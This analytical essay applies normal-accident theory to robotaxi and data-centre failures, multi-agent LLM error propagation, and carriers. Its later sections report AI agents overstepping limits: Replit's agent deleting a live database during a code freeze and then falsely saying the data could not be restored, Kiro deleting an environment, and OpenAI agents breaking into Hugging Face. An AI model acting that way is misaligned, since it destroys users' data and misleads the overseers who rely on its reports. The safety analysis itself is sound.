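Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that was the number of stops, not cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, a spokesperson told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

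SFMTA found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, already handling about 40% more calls than usual, rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency thinks it undercounted the incidents because staff put their main duties first, but it admits it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

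Waymo resumed service the next day, except in places that still had no power.

### How a safeguard became a bottleneck

Asking a person before crossing an unusual junction is sensible for a single car, because it takes only a few seconds and may prevent a crash. A company can also share a small remote staff among many cars if the cars seldom need help at the same time.

Suppose that each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, eight cars need help at any moment, and more than 20 need it only about 0.01% of the time, so a staff of 20 is almost always enough. If a blackout raises each car's share to 10%, an average of 80 cars need help at once, far more than the same staff can handle. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of one operator to 40 cars is close to Waymo's. KQED reported that in March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000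 cars, or one for every 43.

The dark signals were a shared cause, as in a common-mode failure. No car had to malfunction, since the cars used up the help they all relied on just by following their instructions.

Stopped cars also created more work. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed from pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free one car before another could move. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also speculates that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could have made delays grow beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers to its first-responder hotline, the company said at a city hearing in March, so the people trying to clear the road had to wait for Waymo, as the cars did.

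Suspending the service did not end the trouble, since cars still had to park or drive back through dark junctions. Unlike a halted market, a halted car takes up part of the street. *When Stopping Fails*, a June 2026 paper on this problem, points out that many incidents needed first responders, either to contact remote staff or to switch off the self-driving system by hand. When an automated car cannot continue, it enters what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", which often simply means stopping. Smith has argued for years that the definition should include a minimum standard that excludes pausing in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

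The backlog doesn't explain everything. The car at the substation was in the firefighters' way more than two hours before the surge in requests.

### Was it foreseeable?

The evidence favours Smith's view that the road conditions were "unusual – but still foreseeable" over Waymo's description of the combination of circumstances as "a novel challenge". Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allowed for "overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews", which is almost exactly what happened. There had also been a smaller warning on 8 June 2025. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency that day, for a total of 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

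Waymo explained afterwards that it had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was changing them to suit its current scale. It therefore knew that outages produced requests and how many cars it had added. A rough estimate of the number of requests in a large blackout would have revealed the danger.

This was therefore not a system accident in the strict sense. The main sequence was short and mostly linear: the lights failed, requests rose, and cars waited. Even if people must foresee the particular interaction, as Palmer and Maher's view of 2008 requires, Smith and Wansley had named the part that would be overwhelmed. The best argument that it was a system accident is that Waymo may well not have considered jammed streets, depots without power and a blocked hotline in combination. But more reserve staff or fewer requests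 would have prevented most of the harm even if nobody had foreseen that combination. Tight coupling made the staff shortage serious, because a car waiting in a junction immediately delays the traffic behind it.

The accident also shows the difference between the safety of a car and the safety of a fleet. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if that figure is correct, it puts no upper limit on how long 829 of the cars might delay an ambulance.

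### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more information about dark signals and reduces the number of requests they send to the shared staff. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert. Marking regions is the more useful change because it makes the cars less dependent on the staff. However, the cars then make more decisions without human help, and since the whole fleet received the update, a mistake in it could affect every car in the blackout at once. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but did not say by how much.

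The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. They must also report immobilized vehicles, and the DMV can limit fleet sizes. A 2024 state law had already called for the 30-second answer, so not all of the rules were a response to the blackout.

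The 30-second rule addresses the hold times, but answering a call doesn't ensure that the car gets moved. The two-minute rule is stronger, though in a disaster the cars might face blocked roads and need the same remote staff to leave. SFMTA had asked for more, including emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wanted companies to prove that they could handle an earthquake. An earthquake is the harder case because it could cut off mobile networks and leave the cars with no remote help.

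San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout when it objected to Waymo's plan to expand. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked the company for its procedures during major disruptions, found the reply responsive and approved the expansion on 14 August. They treated the objection as outside the scope of their review, partly because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on public roads.

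### Data centres that leave the grid together

Protections that made sense individually also caused collective trouble in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. After a fault on a 230-kilovolt power line, data centres switched themselves to backup power, though the power companies had not cut anyone off. Demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts (MW), more than a large nuclear reactor usually produces.

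The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated the incident. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns operators that data centres and cryptocurrency mines may stop drawing large amounts of power even when the grid's protection clears a fault normally. Power Magazine describes the mechanism NERC found. When a line develops a fault, protective equipment disconnects it and then automatically tries to reconnect it, in case the fault has gone. If it hasn't, each attempt makes the voltage nearby dip again. Equipment inside the data centres counted these dips and, typically after three within a minute, moved the whole site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand disappeared at the third dip and did not return for hours.

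A grid has to match supply and demand continuously. When demand disappears, power stations briefly produce too much, so the frequency of the current rises. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. In the 2024 disturbance, the frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took four minutes to settle, while voltage reached 7% above its nominal level. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks, devices that support it. The disturbance was manageable, but NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of power stations rather than of customers on this scale.

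A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other states, reports that a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 a.m. Data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected, which raised the voltage and led others using 1,099 MW to disconnect as well. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, against a limit of 30, and reliability was not significantly affected. The second set of disconnections is still worrying because it was a small cascade, in which the first data centres disconnected to protect themselves and caused the disturbance that made others disconnect.

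The 2024 event fits Perrow's idea of a system accident better than the San Francisco blackout does, although it did too little damage to be more than a near miss. Utility engineers had designed the reconnection attempts to restore power quickly, data-centre engineers had designed the counters to protect computers from an unreliable supply, and both worked. NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted such losses. But after the first event, the interaction was no longer unexpected. Another 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid in February 2025, and by July 2026 the general danger was well known. PJM had already seen a similar problem on the supply side, when wind and solar equipment disconnected during minor disturbances, and had approved voluntary guidelines for it in 2019.

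### Alerts first, binding rules later

In March 2025 NERC's engineers were still asking whether large electricity users should have to register with it (Bauer, 2025, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*). NERC issued a first alert with recommended practices that September. On 4 May 2026 it issued a more serious one, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "Essential Actions" for the companies that plan and run the grid. It did so because load reductions and oscillations happen within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses" (NERC, 2026, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*), a description that closely matches tight coupling.

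The alert has limited force. Grid companies had to answer 33 questions by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not carrying out its actions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Data centres, whose settings cause the problem, are not subject to NERC's standards. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards and submit the first by 31 December. These will not require data centres to stay connected through a brief dip in voltage. PJM expects that requirement, known as ride-through, in 2027.

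Ride-through would be an effective form of decoupling, because an ordinary line fault would no longer send many sites to backup power at once. Varied settings might also help, since sites that tolerate different numbers of voltage dips would not all disconnect at the third dip. Either measure would expose owners' equipment to slightly more disturbance for the grid's benefit, so owners have little reason to adopt them without a rule.

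AI is relevant here mainly as a reason for building data centres. The published accounts do not break down the lost demand into AI and other computing. They attribute the disconnections to protective equipment rather than to any model's output, so better model behaviour would have made no difference.

### How far AI controls the grid

AI is also entering the control room, where it mostly forecasts and advises. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators recommendations (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). The international engineering association CIGRÉ set up a working group that looked at how AI might help network operators cope with too much data and too heavy a mental load. Handling alarms is an obvious use. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) notes that ordinary weather can set off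 many of them, and that the energy industry has used older forms of AI for decades. The US laboratory NREL has described eGridGPT, a language model for control rooms.

AI could come closest to direct control of the grid in automatic protection, which has to act before a person can. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* lists neural networks that detect certain hard-to-find line faults, but only as an emerging application.

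The present risk therefore comes mostly from data centres as customers and from AI advice that operators can still reject. A blackout caused by an AI system running a large grid on its own remains conjecture. Advice can also do harm, particularly if operators approve it out of habit or if neighbouring grids rely on the same faulty forecast. But an operator has hours to check a doubtful forecast for tomorrow evening against another, while a neural network that disconnects a line acts before anyone sees the alarm.

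## Networks of AI agents

An engineer can reject an AI forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, but when one AI agent hands its work to another, there may be no person in between. Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, so that one plans it, others carry out parts of the plan, and another checks the result. For Perrow's theory, it matters whether a mistake stays where it started, is corrected by a later agent, or becomes the basis for everything that follows. Researchers can test this directly by running the same task many times with the agents arranged differently, which is rarely possible with reactors or markets.

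### A planner, an executor and a critic

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, followed errors through a chain of three agents. The planner answered a multiple-choice question, the executor answered it again after seeing the planner's answer, and the critic saw both answers and gave the final one. Barrak used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (the paper names two different versions), and assigned them to the three roles in eight of the 27 possible ways. The 673 questions covered standardized exams, formal logic and programming. The planners gave wrong answers at these rates:

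| Planner | Exam questions | Logic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13.4% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 28.6% | 11.0% |

Barrak concludes that most final errors begin with the planner. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues repeat this finding in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government. They add that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

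That summary is too pessimistic. Barrak's highest "repair rate" is 10%, for Claude as executor, but the accuracy figures make sense only if this means 10% of all questions, most of which the planner had already answered correctly. Across the eight arrangements, planners gave 901 wrong answers, and the published accuracy figures imply about 690 wrong final answers. The later agents therefore reduced the number of errors by about a quarter. The reduction was about 40% when GPT-4o was the planner and almost zero when the planner was Gemini, the strongest model.

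Barrak's method of assigning blame also counts the error against the planner whenever all three agents answer wrongly, even if the critic would have made the same mistake alone. The study therefore cannot show whether an error was passed between agents or arose because the question was hard for every model. An experiment could distinguish these cases by giving the critic the same questions with and without the planner's wrong answer.

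Barrak also compared plain chains with structured ones, which used a fixed format for handing over answers. On programming questions, three copies of Claude got 61% right in the plain chain and 98% in the structured one. Most of the gain probably came from how the study asked for and recorded answers, rather than from the handovers. Claude was already right about 96% of the time as planner in the structured chains, before any handover, compared with 54% when Barrak tested it alone.

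More worryingly, a plain chain of two copies of Gemini followed by GPT-4o got 72% of the programming questions right, although Gemini alone got 99%. GPT-4o alone got 69%, so as the final reviewer it apparently replaced many right answers with wrong ones. Perrow's objection to added safety devices applies here, since a reviewer is one more part that can fail.

### Five ways to arrange agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget.

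| Arrangement | Links between agents | Tasks failed | Error amplification in transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 53.4% | 1.0 |
| Independent | None; a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 63.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | Agents debate with one another | 52.3% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | A coordinator assigns and checks the work | 53.7% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus direct messages between agents | 54.8% | 5.1 |

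The last column estimates, from the agents' transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures cause, so the figure of 17 for independent agents does not mean that they make 17 times as many mistakes. Independent teams failed only 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18 times as many tasks as a single agent, and Kim and colleagues put this kind of ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams.

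The independent agents never exchange messages, so errors cannot spread between them, but their mistakes pass unchecked into the final output. A coordinator checks them, though on average it only brought the team back to the level of a single agent.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Financial analysis divides into separate pieces of research, and centralized teams succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent succeeded 57% of the time, every kind of team did worse, and independent teams succeeded only 17% of the time. Perrow would call that task tightly coupled, because nobody can reorder the steps. Another possible explanation for the teams' lower scores is that they had to spend much of their computing budget on messages.

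The hybrid teams better match Perrow's idea of interactive complexity. Their agents could affect one another in the most ways, and their rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates are out of date. The ranking of arrangements may stay valid longer, since Kim and colleagues found similar preferences in newer models. But two of the task sets used only 20 tasks per combination, which is too few to compare individual teams reliably.

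### How a mistake becomes a fact

The experiments show how often teams fail, but Reid and colleagues better explain how an error passes from one agent to the next. Their first concern is free-text handovers. They cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents.

In one example, a contractor asks an office assistant to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes the request to a booking agent but omits the departure airport and the class of travel. Travellers at this company are usually executives from head office, so the booking agent fills in their usual details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with required fields would have exposed the gaps, and the booking agent could have asked about them. A form is less useful when an entry is wrong, because a field with the wrong airport in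 it still counts as complete.

Agents also tend to accept one another's output as fact. In AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit project AI Digest, agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a Claude model to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

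This was close to a small system accident. The invented list was an ordinary fault, but it lasted because the file, the agents' stored memories and their reliance on one another's work all reinforced it. Coupling was loose, since people had days to intervene. They did, but their corrections failed because the agents kept getting the false information from the file and from memory. Extra time to intervene is of little use unless people can remove an error from every place where agents have stored it.

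Group discussion can spread mistakes. Developers train models to be agreeable, and Reid and colleagues report that agents tend to move towards whatever the group seems to believe, right or wrong. They suggest hiding the other agents' answers from each agent until it has given its own. This stops agents from copying one another, but they can still make the same mistake independently.

### Five reviewers with one blind spot

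Suppose that five agents review the same piece of work and that each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given error is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Now suppose that 1% of errors fall in a blind spot that all five share, perhaps because they are copies of one model. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall if it misses about 9.1% of the remaining errors. The chance that all five miss an error is then

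0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091⁵ ≈ 0.01,

or about one in 100, which is a thousand times higher. Fifty reviewers would do no better, because all of them would miss the errors in the blind spot. This is a common-mode failure, and it sets a floor under the rate of missed errors, much like the floor Perrow claimed for accidents.

Testing each reviewer alone would not reveal the blind spot, since each misses 10% of errors with or without it. Testing them in pairs is only slightly better. If two reviewers were independent, 1% of errors would get past both, compared with 1.8% if they shared the blind spot. From that small difference, testers would have little reason to expect the thousandfold difference with five reviewers.

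*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a milder version of this effect in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted about 2.1%. With only 17 problems, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. The answer key might also be wrong for some of these problems, in which case correct answers would have been marked wrong.

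Using a better model does not necessarily stop copies of it from making the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested how well models understand their teammates in tasks such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game. When the models had some evidence about a teammate, GPT-5.4-mini misread the teammate 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%. But the chance that three copies would all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen to 0.15%. So when one copy of the weaker model was wrong, the other two were both wrong about half the time, compared with about four times in five for the stronger model.

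Different models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. Reid and colleagues put the agreement at about 60% in a comparison of more than 350 models. If two models picked at random among three wrong options, they would agree about a third of the time. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed.

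Shared errors can also make a system more reliable, depending on how its agents are combined. Beaumaster and Schrater consider two agents that are each wrong 20% of the time. If one backs up the other, so that the task fails only when both are wrong, fully shared errors raise the failure rate to 20%, from 4% with independent errors. If both must be right, fully shared errors lower it from 36% to 20%. Copies of one model are therefore a poor choice for reviewing the same work, but may be a reasonable choice for successive steps of a job.

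*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes the danger in software. If an agent misunderstands a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the tests will repeat the misunderstanding and fail to catch it. A separate testing agent reduces this risk only if it does not pick up the same misunderstanding, for instance from the first agent's code or explanation. Even then, two copies of one model might misread the request in the same way. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, later a critic of Perrow, showing that people have a similar problem: versions of a program written separately can fail on the same inputs.

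Using models from different companies may do less to prevent shared failures than expected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) treats the number of providers as a weak guide to independence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) finds that varied models still fail together when they all read the same faulty evidence, such as a corrupted search index. AI Village already had agents from several companies when the false contact list spread. A firm that relies on several reviewers therefore needs to measure how often all of them miss the same error. It can also add a different kind of check, such as running the program and comparing the result with a known answer.

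### The Replit database

Two of the best-known failures of deployed agents in 2025 each involved a single agent. In July, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

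The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it anyway. If he had believed the message, he might have lost the data for good.

Tom's Hardware quotes messages in which the agent wrote that it had violated explicit instructions and had "panicked instead of thinking". The violation did happen, but the claim of panic is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible human excuse whether or not it matches the process that led to the deletion.

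Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of the development database from the live one, a better way to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. He also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

This was a component failure accident. The agent broke an instruction while it had access to data it did not need to change, and the deletion followed directly. The danger was also familiar, since Lemkin recalled in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the first rule a technical colleague taught him was never to touch the production database. An agent that reliably followed instructions would have prevented the accident, and separate databases would have protected the live data even though this agent disobeyed.

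### Amazon and its coding tools

The facts are less clear in Amazon's case. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report about a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. Four unnamed people told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving one of Amazon's AI tools.

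According to The Decoder's summary, the tools had the same permissions as their operators, and Amazon did not require a second person to review their changes. Briefly's digest of press coverage, *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, gives a slightly different account, in which Kiro normally needed approval from two people but a human error gave it more access than expected.

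Amazon disputed the report in a public rebuttal, blaming a misconfigured role (someone had set access permissions wrongly) and arguing that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said that the event had affected only one service and that no customers had asked about it. According to The Standard, a spokesperson told Reuters that the cause was "user error", not AI. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A later Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reports Amazon's narrower position that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which would allow for an internal failure.

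Amazon and the newspaper's sources both say that the permissions were too broad and that Amazon introduced mandatory peer review afterwards. Amazon blames the person who set the permissions, while the sources blame what the tool did with them. On either view, this was a component failure accident, because it is easy to foresee that a tool with too much access might delete something important.

Each side also has a reason to favor its own account. After Three Mile Island, Perrow noticed that an owner benefits from blaming one person or part. Amazon sells Kiro, and its leaders had set a goal of having 80% of employees use it every week, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The unnamed employees may have had grievances, since Amazon had been cutting jobs and several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts left them with more urgent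 incidents to handle.

Amazon is right that any tool can do damage with excessive permissions, but an agent is riskier than an ordinary script, which deletes only what its author told it to delete, because an agent can choose a destructive step that nobody requested. This is a good reason to give an agent fewer permissions than the engineer using it. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents not work under the credentials of the people they act for.

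It is harder to say whether better alignment would have prevented the interruption, because the published accounts do not include the engineers' instructions. If the engineers wanted a small repair, a better-aligned tool would have asked before deleting the environment. If they told it to rebuild whatever it needed to, it may have done what they asked, and only narrower permissions or a second reviewer would have helped.

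### Whether the Hugging Face incident was a normal accident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's concept to the incident, arguing that complex technology inevitably produces such failures and that society should learn from them. It compares the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experimental program that spread to about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. That accident led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which began with four part-time workers. The essay recommends building a similar capacity to respond to AI agents instead of banning whole categories of experiments.

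This is a reasonable argument for better emergency response, but it does not show that the July incident was a system accident. The essay uses "normal accident" only in the weak sense of an accident that was bound to happen eventually. It does not identify an unforeseen interaction between failures, or a lack of slack that let them spread. It also claims that Perrow never considered whether society might prefer accepting accidents to redesigning a technology. But he wanted to abandon or redesign only systems that could cause a catastrophe, and was prepared to live with accidents in the rest.

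The main objection to calling the incident a normal accident is that the agents may have knowingly exceeded their limits. An agent does this, even without human awareness, if it has been told of a limit, uses that information correctly in its reasoning and acts against the limit anyway. If that happened here, a part failed, much as it did at Replit, and better alignment might have prevented the incident. Developers could also have foreseen the general danger, since they put limits on powerful agents in case some go too far.

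Perrow's argument about the financiers of 2008 supports this objection, since he held that people who knowingly take great risks do not cause a normal accident. But his argument has the same weakness here, because an agent can know that an action is forbidden even if no one has foreseen what the action will set off.

The incident could be a system accident even if better alignment would have prevented it. A relief valve that closed properly would have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, but Perrow still called it a system accident. In almost any accident, investigators can find a part whose better performance would have prevented it. The classification depends more on whether designers and operators could foresee how the failures would interact.

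| Incident | Which part failed? | Was the sequence foreseeable? | Would better alignment have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent, which broke instructions, and the missing barrier around live data | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, December 2025 | The access permissions, and perhaps the tool's choice of action | Yes | Perhaps, depending on the engineers' instructions |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The agents, if they knowingly exceeded their limits | In outline | Probably, if they knowingly exceeded their limits |

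By this test, Replit and Amazon had component failure accidents, and the July incident was probably one too. The strongest evidence for calling it a system accident would be that the agents broke their limits only when many of them worked together. Developers could then have tested one agent thoroughly and found nothing wrong, as a regulator might have if it had examined one of the simulated trading programs that learned to compete less only in one another's presence. OpenAI could check this by repeatedly giving a single agent the same task and access in a secure copy of the environment, and then doing the same with larger groups. The fault would lie mainly in the model if single agents exceeded their limits about as often as agents in groups, but if only the groups did so, the interaction between agents would be the better explanation.

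## Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear weapons

Most of the cases so far are accidents, which cannot show how many similar systems run for decades without one. In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organizations that could easily have had disasters but had avoided them, and tried to find out what people there did differently. Their work on high-reliability organizations became the best-known reply to Perrow.

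The researchers chose flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control, and the Californian utility PG&E. At PG&E they studied the power grid and later the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, according to Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011). The project began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson*, where managers from all three organizations felt they faced the same challenges, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The researchers did not yet know what to ask in formal interviews and questionnaires, which were therefore of little use, so they watched people work instead.

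### What the researchers saw on the carriers

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a workplace that ought to be extremely dangerous. Jets take off and land at short intervals on a small, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Many of the crew are about 20 years old, and almost all leave within about 40 months. The research team followed the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains, from training off California across the Pacific to the South China Sea. One of the researchers tried arranging aircraft on the model the crew uses to plan the deck, and blocked it so thoroughly that on the real ship someone would have had to push a plane overboard.

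The researchers were surprised by how little the crew relied on rank during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck must stop operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Officers may later criticize the decision, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong. At quieter times, units argue with one another over the next day's flights and rarely need a senior officer to settle it. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma about central and local control, because the ship keeps a strict hierarchy but lets authority move to whoever knows most when events are too fast for the chain of command.

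They also credited overlapping checks. A landing jet hooks one of four cables stretched across the deck. Each cable has its own arresting-gear engine, which brakes the plane, and the crew must set all four engines for the plane's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear off the plane's hook, and if it is too light, the plane can roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, two other stations repeat the settings, and up to a dozen people may be listening. This protects well against common-mode failure, since only a mistake at the command level could make all four settings wrong together. The tower has further checks.

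In April 1987 the *Enterprise* made its 250,000th arrested landing, which represents about a million engine settings. No recorded setting error had cost it an aircraft. Such a record is impressive, but it does not prove a rate of zero. If *n* attempts produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate a clean record would occur about 5% of the time:

(1 − 3/*n*)^*n* ≈ 0.05.

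A million settings without a serious error are therefore consistent with a rate of up to three per million. The researchers estimated about one per million, based on experienced crew members' recollection of six or seven such errors in the whole fleet over twenty years. Nobody documented the errors that crews corrected in time, so it is impossible to tell how often the overlapping checks were needed.

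The Navy also keeps slack in its staffing. Some units normally work below capacity so they can take over from one that fails, and most officers know several jobs besides their own.

Constant training keeps carrier operations going despite the turnover. Almost everyone except the most junior is both teaching and learning, and experienced petty officers carry knowledge from ship to ship. Rochlin and colleagues think the turnover even helps, because newcomers question routines and the crew has less chance to become complacent. But training takes time at sea, which costs money. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the risks were visibly higher. The *Enterprise* had recently run aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because the Navy had combined most of two exercises into one. These cases fit Wolf's finding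 that refineries with fewer resources had more releases.

The group also credited attitudes. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022) write in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* that people in these organizations were unusually willing to report errors and that their superiors rewarded them for it. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that leaders gave safety and performance equal weight and that everyone agreed on both goals. Air traffic controllers shared many of these practices but worked under calmer conditions. They had long training and a relatively stable staff, and fixed rules kept aircraft about five miles apart, leaving a generous margin for mistakes.

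### Five habits, and how to test them

In 1999 the organizational psychologist Karl Weick, with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, condensed this research into five habits of attention, which they called mindfulness. These examples all come from the carriers except the refinery pump, which comes from *High reliability organizations* (2019).

| Habit | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a small lapse as a sign of weakness elsewhere | Refinery staff look for the reason a pump keeps failing |
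| Reluctance to simplify | Keep questioning the usual explanation | New officers challenge old routines, and veteran petty officers defend them |
| Sensitivity to operations | Maintain a shared picture of what is happening now | Crew members monitor several radio channels for anything out of place |
| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to contain errors they failed to prevent | Officers learn one another's jobs so they can take over in an emergency |
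| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | A junior sailor stops flight operations |

The first habit might have saved the reactor at Three Mile Island, because managers who had it would have sent out the memo about Davis-Besse. But Perrow's answer about the flood of reports still applies. Nobody can investigate every event as a possible first sign of a meltdown, so managers with this habit would still need some other way to decide which signals matter.

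People may also learn less from near misses as a system becomes safer. Dekker and colleagues explain that in moderately safe industries, such as chemical production, accidents tend to have the same ingredients as small incidents, so studying incidents helps prevent accidents. In airline travel, which is extremely safe, the remaining accidents tend to come from ordinary work interacting in unusual ways. Incident reports are less likely to include those interactions, because each part looks normal.

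*High reliability organizations* suggests that outsiders could score an organization on the five habits before it has a serious failure. If the scores predicted later accidents, this would be much stronger evidence than the original studies provide. Roberts acknowledges that most research still starts by picking organizations that the researchers already think are, or should be, highly reliable. Finding that 90% of safe organizations train their staff constantly would not be evidence that training improves safety if 90% of accident-prone organizations did so too. Perrow made the same complaint about accident investigations.

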